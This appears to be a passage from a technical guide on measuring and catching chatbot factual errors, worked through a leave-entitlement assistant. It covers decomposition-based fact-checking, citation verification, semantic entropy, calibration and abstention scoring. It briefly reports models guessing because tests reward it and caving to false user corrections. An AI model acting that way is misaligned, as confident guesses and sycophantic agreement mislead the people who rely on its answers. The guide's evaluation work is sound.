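Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested consistency over a longer period and with questions closer to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber.

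The fact-checkers wrote reference answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They then labelled the chatbots' repeated replies by hand, checking whether the replies were accurate, up to date and open about their sources and uncertainty, whether they stayed materially the same over time, and whether they treated democratic questions fairly.

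Many of the answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. The most common weaknesses were that chatbots sometimes gave an old policy or figure as the current one, and that several gave one answer for the whole UK where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. An assistant that told every employee "You get 25 days" would make the second kind of mistake.

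Full Fact found only a few clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model stopped giving an answer that had made sense. Because it asked questions every day, Full Fact could catch failures that a single test might miss. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, but they can show which kinds of error to look for.

### Testing your own system

No published score gives the error rate of a particular leave assistant, because each assistant has its own documents, settings and users. An employer can measure that rate by asking the assistant a few hundred questions and having somebody who knows the leave rules check the answers.

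The questions should be drawn at random from real use, such as the records of a pilot. Questions that the project team makes up are likely to be clearer than the ones employees type. They can also make the model look more accurate than it is if they ask about things that don't exist. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that did not exist, but made more errors about obscure ones that did. Similarly, an assistant may correctly say it doesn't know of an invented "founder's day allowance" but still get the real rule on unpaid leave wrong.

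The test should run the assistant with the same model, settings and documents that staff will use. A person then marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or declined by checking it against the employee's start date and the rule in force, not against the assistant's copy of the handbook. Software can do some of the marking, but a person has to check a sample of its marks.

Marking errors distort the measured error rate most when the assistant is rarely wrong. Suppose it is wrong 2% of the time, and the marker misses 20% of the wrong answers and fails 3% of the right ones. The measured error rate will be 2% × 80% + 98% × 3%, or about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. Having a second person check every reply marked wrong would remove most of that excess with little work.

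### How much a sample can prove

Suppose the employer checks 300 replies and finds no errors. If the assistant were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding none would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so an error rate of 1% is barely compatible with the result. In general, if *n* replies contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* at the usual 95% confidence level.

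When the sample does contain errors, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which Kelly and colleagues also use for some of their scores. If *p* is the share of replies that are wrong, the interval runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The same 4% error rate means quite different things in samples of different sizes:

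| Errors found | 95% interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 12 of 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 120 of 3,000 | 3.4% to 4.8% |

Making the interval a tenth as wide takes roughly 100 times as many replies. For no errors in 300 replies, the Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 1.3% instead of 1%, because it allows for error in both directions. The 100% scores in the table for Humanity's First Exam are also less certain than they look, because a perfect result on 136 families has an interval of 97.3% to 100%.

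The decision to stop checking should depend on the upper limit of the error rate. In the earlier example, a $15 review that catches 80% of errors, each costing $5,000, pays for itself as long as the error rate is above 0.375%. A sample of 300 replies without an error can't rule out a rate of 1%, so it doesn't justify dropping the review. The employer would need about 800 replies without an error.

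The average error rate can also be low while the assistant is often wrong for one group. If only a tenth of the questions come from employees with less than two years' service, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 answers are correct, the error rate could be nearly 10% for that group, the one most at risk of being told "25 days". The employer can instead draw 150 questions from each group and weight each group's results by its share of all questions. Nine errors among the newer staff and none among the rest would give an estimated error rate of 6% for newer staff and 0.6% overall.

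These formulas assume that each reply is a separate test, so asking one question 300 times does not count as 300 tests. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but 100 questions asked three times each are closer to 100 cases than to 300. Kelly and colleagues handle the same problem by treating each family of prompts as one unit when they calculate most of their intervals.

Results also go out of date, as happened with the formatting test, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 later scored much lower. If the employer keeps its labelled questions, it can rerun them whenever the model, the handbook or the leave rule changes. When the rule changes, the employer needs to correct the expected answers first, or the test will count up-to-date answers as wrong.

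## Checking factual claims against sources

To find out how often its leave assistant is wrong, an employer needs a person or a program to check the replies. A reply of several sentences is hard to grade as a whole because it can mix true claims, false claims and remarks that are neither. Most automated fact-checkers therefore split the reply into claims, look for evidence on each and combine the verdicts.

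*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces this approach to FActScore, a method from 2023. FActScore breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a reference source supports. Two well-known successors, SAFE and MiniCheck, followed in 2024. SAFE rewrites facts that contain words such as "he" so that they make sense alone, then looks up each fact with a web search. MiniCheck is a small model that only judges whether a given document supports a given statement.

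### A four-sentence answer, step by step

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 an employee asks how much leave they get. The assistant replies, "You joined in June 2025 and have 18 months' service. That gives you 25 days of annual leave a year. You can carry five of them over. It's a generous allowance, so do take a proper break." The checking software would go through six steps:

1. It splits the text into claims. The first sentence contains two, the start date and the length of service.
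2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. "That gives you 25 days" needs the length of service and the date.
3. It drops what nobody can check. The last sentence is an opinion followed by advice.
4. It searches the personnel records and the leave rules for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. It judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient.
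6. It combines the verdicts.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The employee joined the company in June 2025. | Personnel record with a start date of 1 June 2025 | Supported |
| The employee had 18 months' service on 1 December 2026. | The same record | Supported |
| An employee with 18 months' service gets 25 days of annual leave a year under the rule in force on 1 December 2026. | Leave rule: 25 days with at least two years' service, otherwise 20 | Contradicted |
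| The employee can carry five days of annual leave over [from 2026 into 2027]. | Leave rule, which doesn't mention carrying leave over | Insufficient |

The evidence supports two of the reply's four claims, so the reply scores 50%. The score is a poor guide to whether the employee should see the reply, because the one claim that answers the question is false. It also depends on how the software splits the text. If the software had treated the first sentence as one claim, the score would have been one in three. The assistant could also have raised the score to four in six by adding the employee's job title and department.

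Deciding whether to release a reply requires a stricter rule. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses one for complicated sentences. If the evidence contradicts any part, the whole sentence counts as refuted, and if it supports every part, the sentence counts as supported. Otherwise the software searches again for evidence on the unresolved parts, and returns "not enough information" if that doesn't settle them. This rule would reject the leave reply because of its third claim. Even if the assistant had correctly written "20 days", the reply would still be unresolved because of the fourth.

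Some checkers merge "contradicted" and "insufficient" into "not supported". That is enough for a score, but the employer needs to tell them apart because its software can correct the number of days from the rule but can only refer the employee to HR about the carry-over.

### Extracting the claims

Errors in the first three steps affect everything after them. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that handles these steps more carefully than earlier methods do. For each sentence, a language model first decides whether anything in it is verifiable and cuts the rest. It then checks for ambiguity. For example, "They will update the policy next year" doesn't specify who "they" are, which policy is meant or which year. If readers would probably agree on the meaning from the context, the model rewrites the sentence.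 If not, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. Finally, the model splits what remains into claims. It puts inferred words in square brackets, as in the last row of the table above, because they are less reliable than words in the original.

The two researchers, who work at Microsoft, compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. All the methods ran on the same model, GPT-4o:

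| Method | Verifiable information captured | Unverifiable information left out | Claims that follow from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% |

VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the answer, but they leave out 44% of its verifiable information, so any errors there go unchecked. DnD leaves out little, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the answer, so a checker may fault the assistant for things it never wrote. GPT-4o also did the scoring, though Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand and agreed with 97% of its judgments about what the claims covered.

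Claimify extracts claims cautiously, so some sentences are never checked. An employer using such a method should mark those sentences as unchecked, because a reader who sees a score of 100% will assume it covers the whole reply.

### Lost context

A claim can lose its meaning when software separates it from the surrounding text. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. Splitting it at "and" produces a second claim that begins with "He". The software requires every name, date and number in the original to appear in at least one claim, since losing one can reverse a verdict. This split passes that test because Einstein's name is in the first claim. A second test therefore looks for claims that don't make sense alone, and a repair step replaces "He" with the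 name. The repaired claim is still slightly wrong, because Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922.

Some missing context is harder to spot than an unclear pronoun. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine software shortening "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "Miller has been described as an architect". A fact-checking system might then find a building architect named John Miller and mark the claim as supported.

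To measure how often missing context matters, researchers had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible. They then searched for evidence on the short and full versions separately and compared the verdicts. With Google searches, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of the other methods' claims. This suggests that even Claimify, the best method, leaves out context that could change the verdict, although some of the differences may come from the searches finding different pages.

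### How finely to split

There is no natural point at which software should stop splitting a sentence into smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become two claims, one for each state, but the splitting could continue until it produced "California exists".

When a text passes only if every claim in it passes, splitting it too finely can cause a true text to fail. If a checker correctly passes 95% of true claims and its errors are independent, an entirely true text has a 66% chance of passing when split into eight claims, but only a 31% chance when split into 23. If a text is split too little, one verdict has to cover several facts, and the checker may overlook a false one.

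Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split text to suit a particular checker, MiniCheck. The training rewarded it when MiniCheck reached the right verdict and when the claims met a list of quality criteria. They report results as F1, which combines how often a verdict is right when the checker gives it with how often the checker gives that verdict when it should:

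| Method | Claims per text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.92 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| Trained model | 8.14 | 71.8% |

All three methods used the same underlying model. Without any training, VeriScore's prompt came within two points of the trained model and produced about as many claims. Much of the improvement over FActScore may therefore come from choosing a sensible claim size.

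TriQua, a system by Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, keeps claims both small and complete by storing a basic claim, such as "France has a population of 64.5 million", with its conditions attached separately, such as "in 2026" and "excluding overseas departments". The checker sees the claim and its conditions together but can mark one condition as wrong, and the claim then gets partial credit. On 157 biographies generated by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain in accuracy is small, but marking the exact error also saves a person time. Partial credit is more useful for finding errors than for deciding whether to release an answer, because "25 days under the current rule" might earn half marks for citing the current rule even though the number is wrong.

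### When splitting makes checking worse

Studies disagree about whether splitting helps at all. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that the answer depends on how well the evidence matches each part. They took 399 complicated rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators judged each small claim and marked the passages that bore on it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whole rumours as true or false:

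| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Small claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Small claims, with all the evidence repeated, and the annotators' verdicts | 0.587 |
| Small claims, each with only its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Small claims, each with only its own evidence, and the annotators' verdicts | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence matches each small claim and the verdicts on those claims are reliable. The clear gain, in the last row, came from combining matched evidence with correct verdicts supplied by annotators, whom a working checker would not have. With matched evidence alone, splitting did slightly worse than checking the rumour whole.

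Matching the evidence made a large difference when the model had to use another program's verdicts or its own earlier ones. With its own verdicts, it scored 0.596 on matched evidence and 0.434 on repeated evidence, though these figures come from a smaller set of rumours and aren't strictly comparable with the table. On MMM-Fact, a separate collection of claims with six to ten sources each, splitting the claims and repeating all the evidence cut the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

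In the leave example, this could happen if the software gives the judging model the whole handbook for every claim. The model will find "25 days" in it and may mark the employee's 25 days as supported, missing the condition about two years' service. Giving the model only the leave rule and the employee's start date makes that mistake less likely.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a checker does less harm by returning "unverified" than by returning a wrong verdict. They compared Qwen, which returned "unverified" for 16% of the small claims, with a more cautious program that did so for 35%. The cautious program's verdicts were less accurate overall, but judgments of whole rumours were about equally good with either set, which fits the argument. However, the cautious program caught only 4% of the false small claims, compared with 31% for Qwen, so it would be of little use to an employer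 looking for errors.

ElementCheck decides whether to split a sentence by drawing a graph of its entities and the factual links between them. If the graph is connected and compact, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks the links one by one. It keeps the full sentence as context in both cases, so conditions and negations aren't lost. Wang and colleagues report that this method gave the best average results across five groups of models and used resources efficiently.

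### Judging the evidence, and mistakes in the tests

Once a claim has been paired with evidence, a model checks whether the evidence supports the claim. Developers choose this model by its scores on published tests, but those tests contain errors.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 tests. Each example consists of a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every example. People then examined the 344 examples in which a model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that three automated judges found convincing. The label was wrong in 117 and the example was ambiguous in 159, so the model was clearly wrong in only 68.

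Many of the ambiguous examples depend on what the reader is expected to know. In one, a judge has to recognise "Red Devils" as a nickname for Manchester United. Others involve rounding, such as whether a document that gives a figure as 1,000.3 supports a statement that gives it as 1,000.

Mislabelled and ambiguous examples made up 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original tests, because they had filtered and sampled the examples beforehand and hadn't examined all of them by hand. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth in the ranking, behind larger models that it had seemed to beat. The correction may have slightly favoured those larger models, because Seo and colleagues used four similar models to select the examples that people re-examined. They left those four out of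 the ranking but kept related models in it.

MiniCheck's main weakness was multi-step reasoning. On ordinary examples it scored 82.0, close to the 85.4 of OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex material, it scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. The leave claim needs multi-step reasoning because the judge has to take the length of service from one record, compare it with a threshold in another and pick the right half of the rule. Training another small model on an additional 25,200 artificial examples that draw on several documents raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0. Putting nine worked examples in the prompt also improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models that Seo and colleagues tested.

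Much stronger models have since come out and probably make fewer mistakes. Flaws in the tests, like errors in marking, matter more when a model is rarely wrong.

### True claims that mislead, and missing ones

A reply can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the assistant tells the employee, "You get 20 days because you work part-time." Both facts are true, so each passes when checked separately. But part-time work isn't the reason for the 20 days, and an employee who believes it is won't expect 25 days after two years. Magomere and colleagues reduce this problem by having the model list causal, temporal and other links before it splits a sentence, and then keep those links in the resulting claims.

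Sometimes a reply implies a conclusion without using a linking word: "You have worked here in two calendar years, 2025 and 2026. Employees with at least two years' service get 25 days." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the employee gets 25 days, even though the employee may have less than two years' service. To catch this, the checker must also write down what a reader would conclude from the whole reply and check that conclusion as another claim.

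Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing in the text to check. For example, an employee asks in December 2026 how their leave will work over the next year, and the assistant replies, "You get 20 days." That is true on the day, but the employee will qualify for 25 days in June 2027, when they reach two years' service. FActScore's measure would still give the reply 100%. Liu and colleagues point out in their account of TriQua that a score based only on the share of supported claims can reward saying less.

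SAFE deals with this by setting a target, *K*, for the number of supported facts in a good answer. It then combines two shares:

- precision, *P* = supported claims ÷ all checkable claims
- recall, *R* = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- score = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If *K* is four and a reply makes only one claim, which is supported, its precision is 100%, its recall is 25% and its score is 40%. But somebody has to choose *K*, and the formula counts supported facts whether or not they are relevant, so four true facts about the employee's department would score 100%. VeriFact, a later method, compares answers with a list of reference facts instead. An employer can easily write such a list for common questions. For the employee's question, the list would contain the current allowance, the date it changes and the new allowance.

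### Outdated sources and sources that copy one another

The outdated handbook page is still a problem for all of these methods, because they compare claims with whatever the search finds. Adding a date to each claim, as in "under the rule in force on 1 December 2026", helps only if the documents also include the dates they took effect and expired, and someone at the employer keeps those dates correct.

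Some claims need to be checked against sources from an earlier date rather than the latest ones. Akhter and colleagues used only news articles from within two days of each event, because they wanted to know what a checker could have established at the time. Similarly, a dispute about leave taken in 2024 depends on the rule that applied in 2024.

When the search returns both an old page and a new one, the evidence conflicts. ElementCheck treats a conflict it can't resolve as "not enough information". That is a safe default for a web search, but the employer can resolve such conflicts by stating in advance that the signed policy overrides the handbook and the handbook overrides emails.

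Several pages that agree can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose each of three pages has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their authors worked independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, it is 10%, the same as for one page. A checker that only counts supporting pages will treat the two cases alike, so a person or program should trace the claim to its earliest source and count each origin once. Signs of copying include identical wording, shared mistakes and links to the same report. Tracing the leave rule is simple because, however many staff guides repeat it, only the policy has authority.

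### Three checks on a citation

A citation promises that a reader can look the claim up. Checking it takes three separate questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Does it support the claim?

Software can usually check whether a source exists by looking it up in a catalogue, and whether it contains the quoted words by searching the text. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires a person, or a capable model, to read the relevant passage. Even an exact quotation can fail this last check. For example, "Employees get 25 days" might be copied word for word from a sentence that begins "After two years' service".

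A Delaware lawyer whose brief was found to contain false quotations deleted the quotation marks, which removed the evidence that the second check would have used. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), an order of the state's Court of Chancery, describes what happened. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version. It kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them. The day after that, he insisted that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

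One of those authorities was Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp., a 2002 Delaware decision. The corrected brief cited it to support the claim that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have financial interests aligned with the company's. The judge found that this claim doesn't appear in the decision, which concerns using a company's money for personal benefit. A program that only looked up case names and matched quotations would have passed the corrected citation, since the case exists and the brief no longer attributed a quotation to it.

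The judge, Lori Will, ordered the lawyer to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed statements, and whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's committee on AI. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations in the original brief, and he filed it without rechecking them or verifying the authorities himself. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500. It spared the firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. His clients won the underlying dispute even though the brief misreported its sources.

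The judge, Will, had seen the same mixture of errors a year earlier in a motion by a man representing himself, and noted in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025) that some of the cited authorities "do not stand for the cited propositions". A law firm's summary, Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), describes citations that ranged from complete inventions to real cases that didn't support the point. The man said, inaccurately, that he had confirmed them all. "Confirmed" can mean any of the three checks, so an employer that asks staff to verify citations should specify all three and ask staff to record the passage that supports each claim.

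### What supplying documents to the model guarantees

Many assistants use a technique called retrieval. Software splits documents into passages, finds the few that best match the question and puts them in the prompt before the model writes its reply.

The software can log which passages it supplied, so an employer can know for certain what the model had to work from. Everything else can go wrong:

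- The collection may lack the rule in force. The employer has to fix this by maintaining the documents, because a better model can't find a rule that isn't there.
- The search may return the wrong passage, or half of the right one. If the software stores each sentence separately, it may find "Employees with at least two years' service get 25 days" and miss "Everyone else gets 20". Keeping a rule and its exceptions in one passage prevents this.
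- The model may have the right passage and misapply it, or fill a gap from its training. A check of each claim against the supplied passages can catch this.

Retrieval makes errors less common, as web search did in the HalluHard tests, but doesn't eliminate them. The Delaware lawyer drafted his brief with the help of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and still filed invented quotations.

Telling a model to answer only from the supplied passages is another restriction, and the model can fail to follow it. Requiring the model to quote the sentence it relies on makes failures easier to detect, because ordinary software can confirm that the sentence appears in the passage. A person or a judging model then only has to check whether that sentence supports the claim.

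The checker also needs some sources of its own, because it will miss errors in any document that both it and the assistant rely on. For the leave assistant, the employer can have the checker read the start date from the payroll system and the allowance from the signed policy, while the assistant continues to search the handbook. Their answers will then differ whenever the handbook is out of date, and somebody can correct the page before the next employee asks.

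## Estimating confidence and declining to answer

Sometimes there is no document to check an answer against. Suppose the leave assistant's search fails, an employee with 18 months' service asks how much leave they get, and the model answers from its training alone. Software can't compare the answer with the leave rule, but it can look for signs that the model is guessing. It can:

- ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree
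- read the probabilities that the model computed for the tokens in its answer
- ask the model how confident it is
- read the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to each token.

Each method estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the estimate is too high, the assistant can abstain, which means declining to answer.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing repeated answers word for word makes a model look less certain than it is, because "25 days" and "You get 25 days a year" differ in wording but agree on the fact. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning instead. The software takes four steps:

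1. It asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. It uses a language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false.
3. It works out the share of answers, *p*, in each group.
4. It adds up −*p* ln *p* over all the groups.

Suppose seven of ten answers mean 25 days, two mean 20 and one means 22. The semantic entropy is

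−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides the result by the highest possible value, ln 10 (2.30), which turns 0.80 into 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another comparison, weights each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting all answers equally, which requires access to those probabilities.

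| Ten answers for the employee with 18 months' service | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All "20 days" | 0 |
| All "25 days" | 0 |
| Seven "25 days", two "20 days", one "22 days" | 0.80 |
| Ten different numbers | 2.30 |

The top two rows show the method's main weakness. If the training text contained an old handbook that granted 25 days after one year, the model may answer "25 days" every time. Its semantic entropy is then 0, the same as if it were right every time. Semantic entropy measures how consistently a model answers, so it is useful only where wrong answers vary more than right ones.

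The score also applies to the question as a whole rather than to any one answer. In the third row, 0.80 is a reason to distrust all ten answers, but it doesn't show that the two in the minority are right. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims by drawing 25 answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. But a claim that all 25 answers contradict has an entropy of 0, the same as a claim they all support, so an employer using this version should also check which group the answers fall into.

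### The 2024 experiment and later tests

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on six models and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and arithmetic. They wanted to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for no good reason. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

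They compared semantic entropy with a version of each of the other three approaches. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning among ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its own answer is true, after it sees alternatives | 0.698 |
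| Naive entropy | Token probabilities, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | The model's internal activity, read by a trained classifier | 0.687 |

The classifier did even worse on questions about a subject it hadn't been trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, so it avoids this problem, but it depends on grouping the answers correctly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

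Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, software wrote questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 those questions and measured how far the new answers agreed with the claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

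The models in that experiment are very old, but later studies found similar limits. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results and found that most methods score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In 2025 studies they cite, the best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68–0.72 on biographies.

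Researchers have tried to improve both the grouping and the answers that go into it. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes SINdex, a 2025 method that groups answers by numerical similarity and accounts for how coherent each group is. It also notes that asking a model several times takes extra computation. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes extra training to make answers more diverse. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable by itself, because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of its answers, and proposes adjusting for this. Researchers are also still developing detectors that read a model's internal activity. The one in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses activity at every token and learns from answers labelled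 by another model as factual or hallucinated.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simpler check on more recent models. Each model answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it abstained. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate, from which the share of wrong answers follows:

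| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It removed only a third of Opus 4.5's, perhaps because that model already declined about a third of the questions and made its remaining errors consistently. Comparing ten answers instead of two would probably catch more errors, but not those a model repeats every time.

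### Asking again in a new conversation

Repeated answers are informative only if the earlier ones don't influence the later ones. If an employee wrongly insists that the allowance is 25 days and the assistant changes its answer to match, it may just repeat the mistake when asked again in the same conversation.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested whether a model can still answer correctly after accepting a false correction. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, pressed it with a false correction until it agreed, and then asked again. In 46 such cases, the small model Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer 16 times when it could see the whole conversation and 42 times when it saw only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement.

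The effect was much weaker in other models. Comparable tests on Qwen and DeepSeek models found no statistically significant difference. Six larger models that the researchers accessed over the internet had accepted a total of 87 false corrections. They recovered the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one. A consistency check is still safer in a new conversation, where the model cannot copy its earlier answer.

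### Calibration

To decide whether to release an answer, an employer needs to know what a confidence score means in practice. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that turn out right. Suppose the leave assistant gives a confidence with each of 350 answers, and a person marks them:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
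| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The assistant is well calibrated at 60% and 80% but overconfident at 95%. The employer can correct for this by treating a stated 95% as 85%, as long as the questions and the model stay the same.

Reinforcement learning, a training stage after pretraining that rewards preferred outputs, can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, whereas later training may reward something else.

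Good calibration doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose the assistant replies "25 days" to everybody with 80% confidence, and this is right only for the 80% of askers who have at least two years' service. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. To be useful for abstention, a score also has to discriminate, meaning it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC measures this.

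Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To get its error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, leaving 36 of the 75 it had for every 100 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share withheld was about 28%. It fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95, a higher score than they found for any published method on questions of this kind.

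### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that even a model with useful information about its own uncertainty may not act on it, because most tests reward guessing. On these tests, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could score a 5 or 6.

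Ranking models by accuracy can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost four times as many errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would also reject the consistency check in the table above, although it removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models, so scoring by accuracy can favour guessing throughout development.

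### A rule for when to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each test question, along with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

This penalty makes *t* the break-even point. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

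*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The result is positive when *p* is greater than *t* and negative when it is smaller. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% confident can expect (0.60 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. One that is 90% confident can expect +0.6 points and should answer. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.)

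An employer can also use the formula in reverse to choose a threshold. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). When *L* is 5, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. Abstaining also does some harm if it sends the employee to HR. If that harm is *a*, on a scale where a right answer does 1 unit of good, the threshold falls to (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 5 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 75%.

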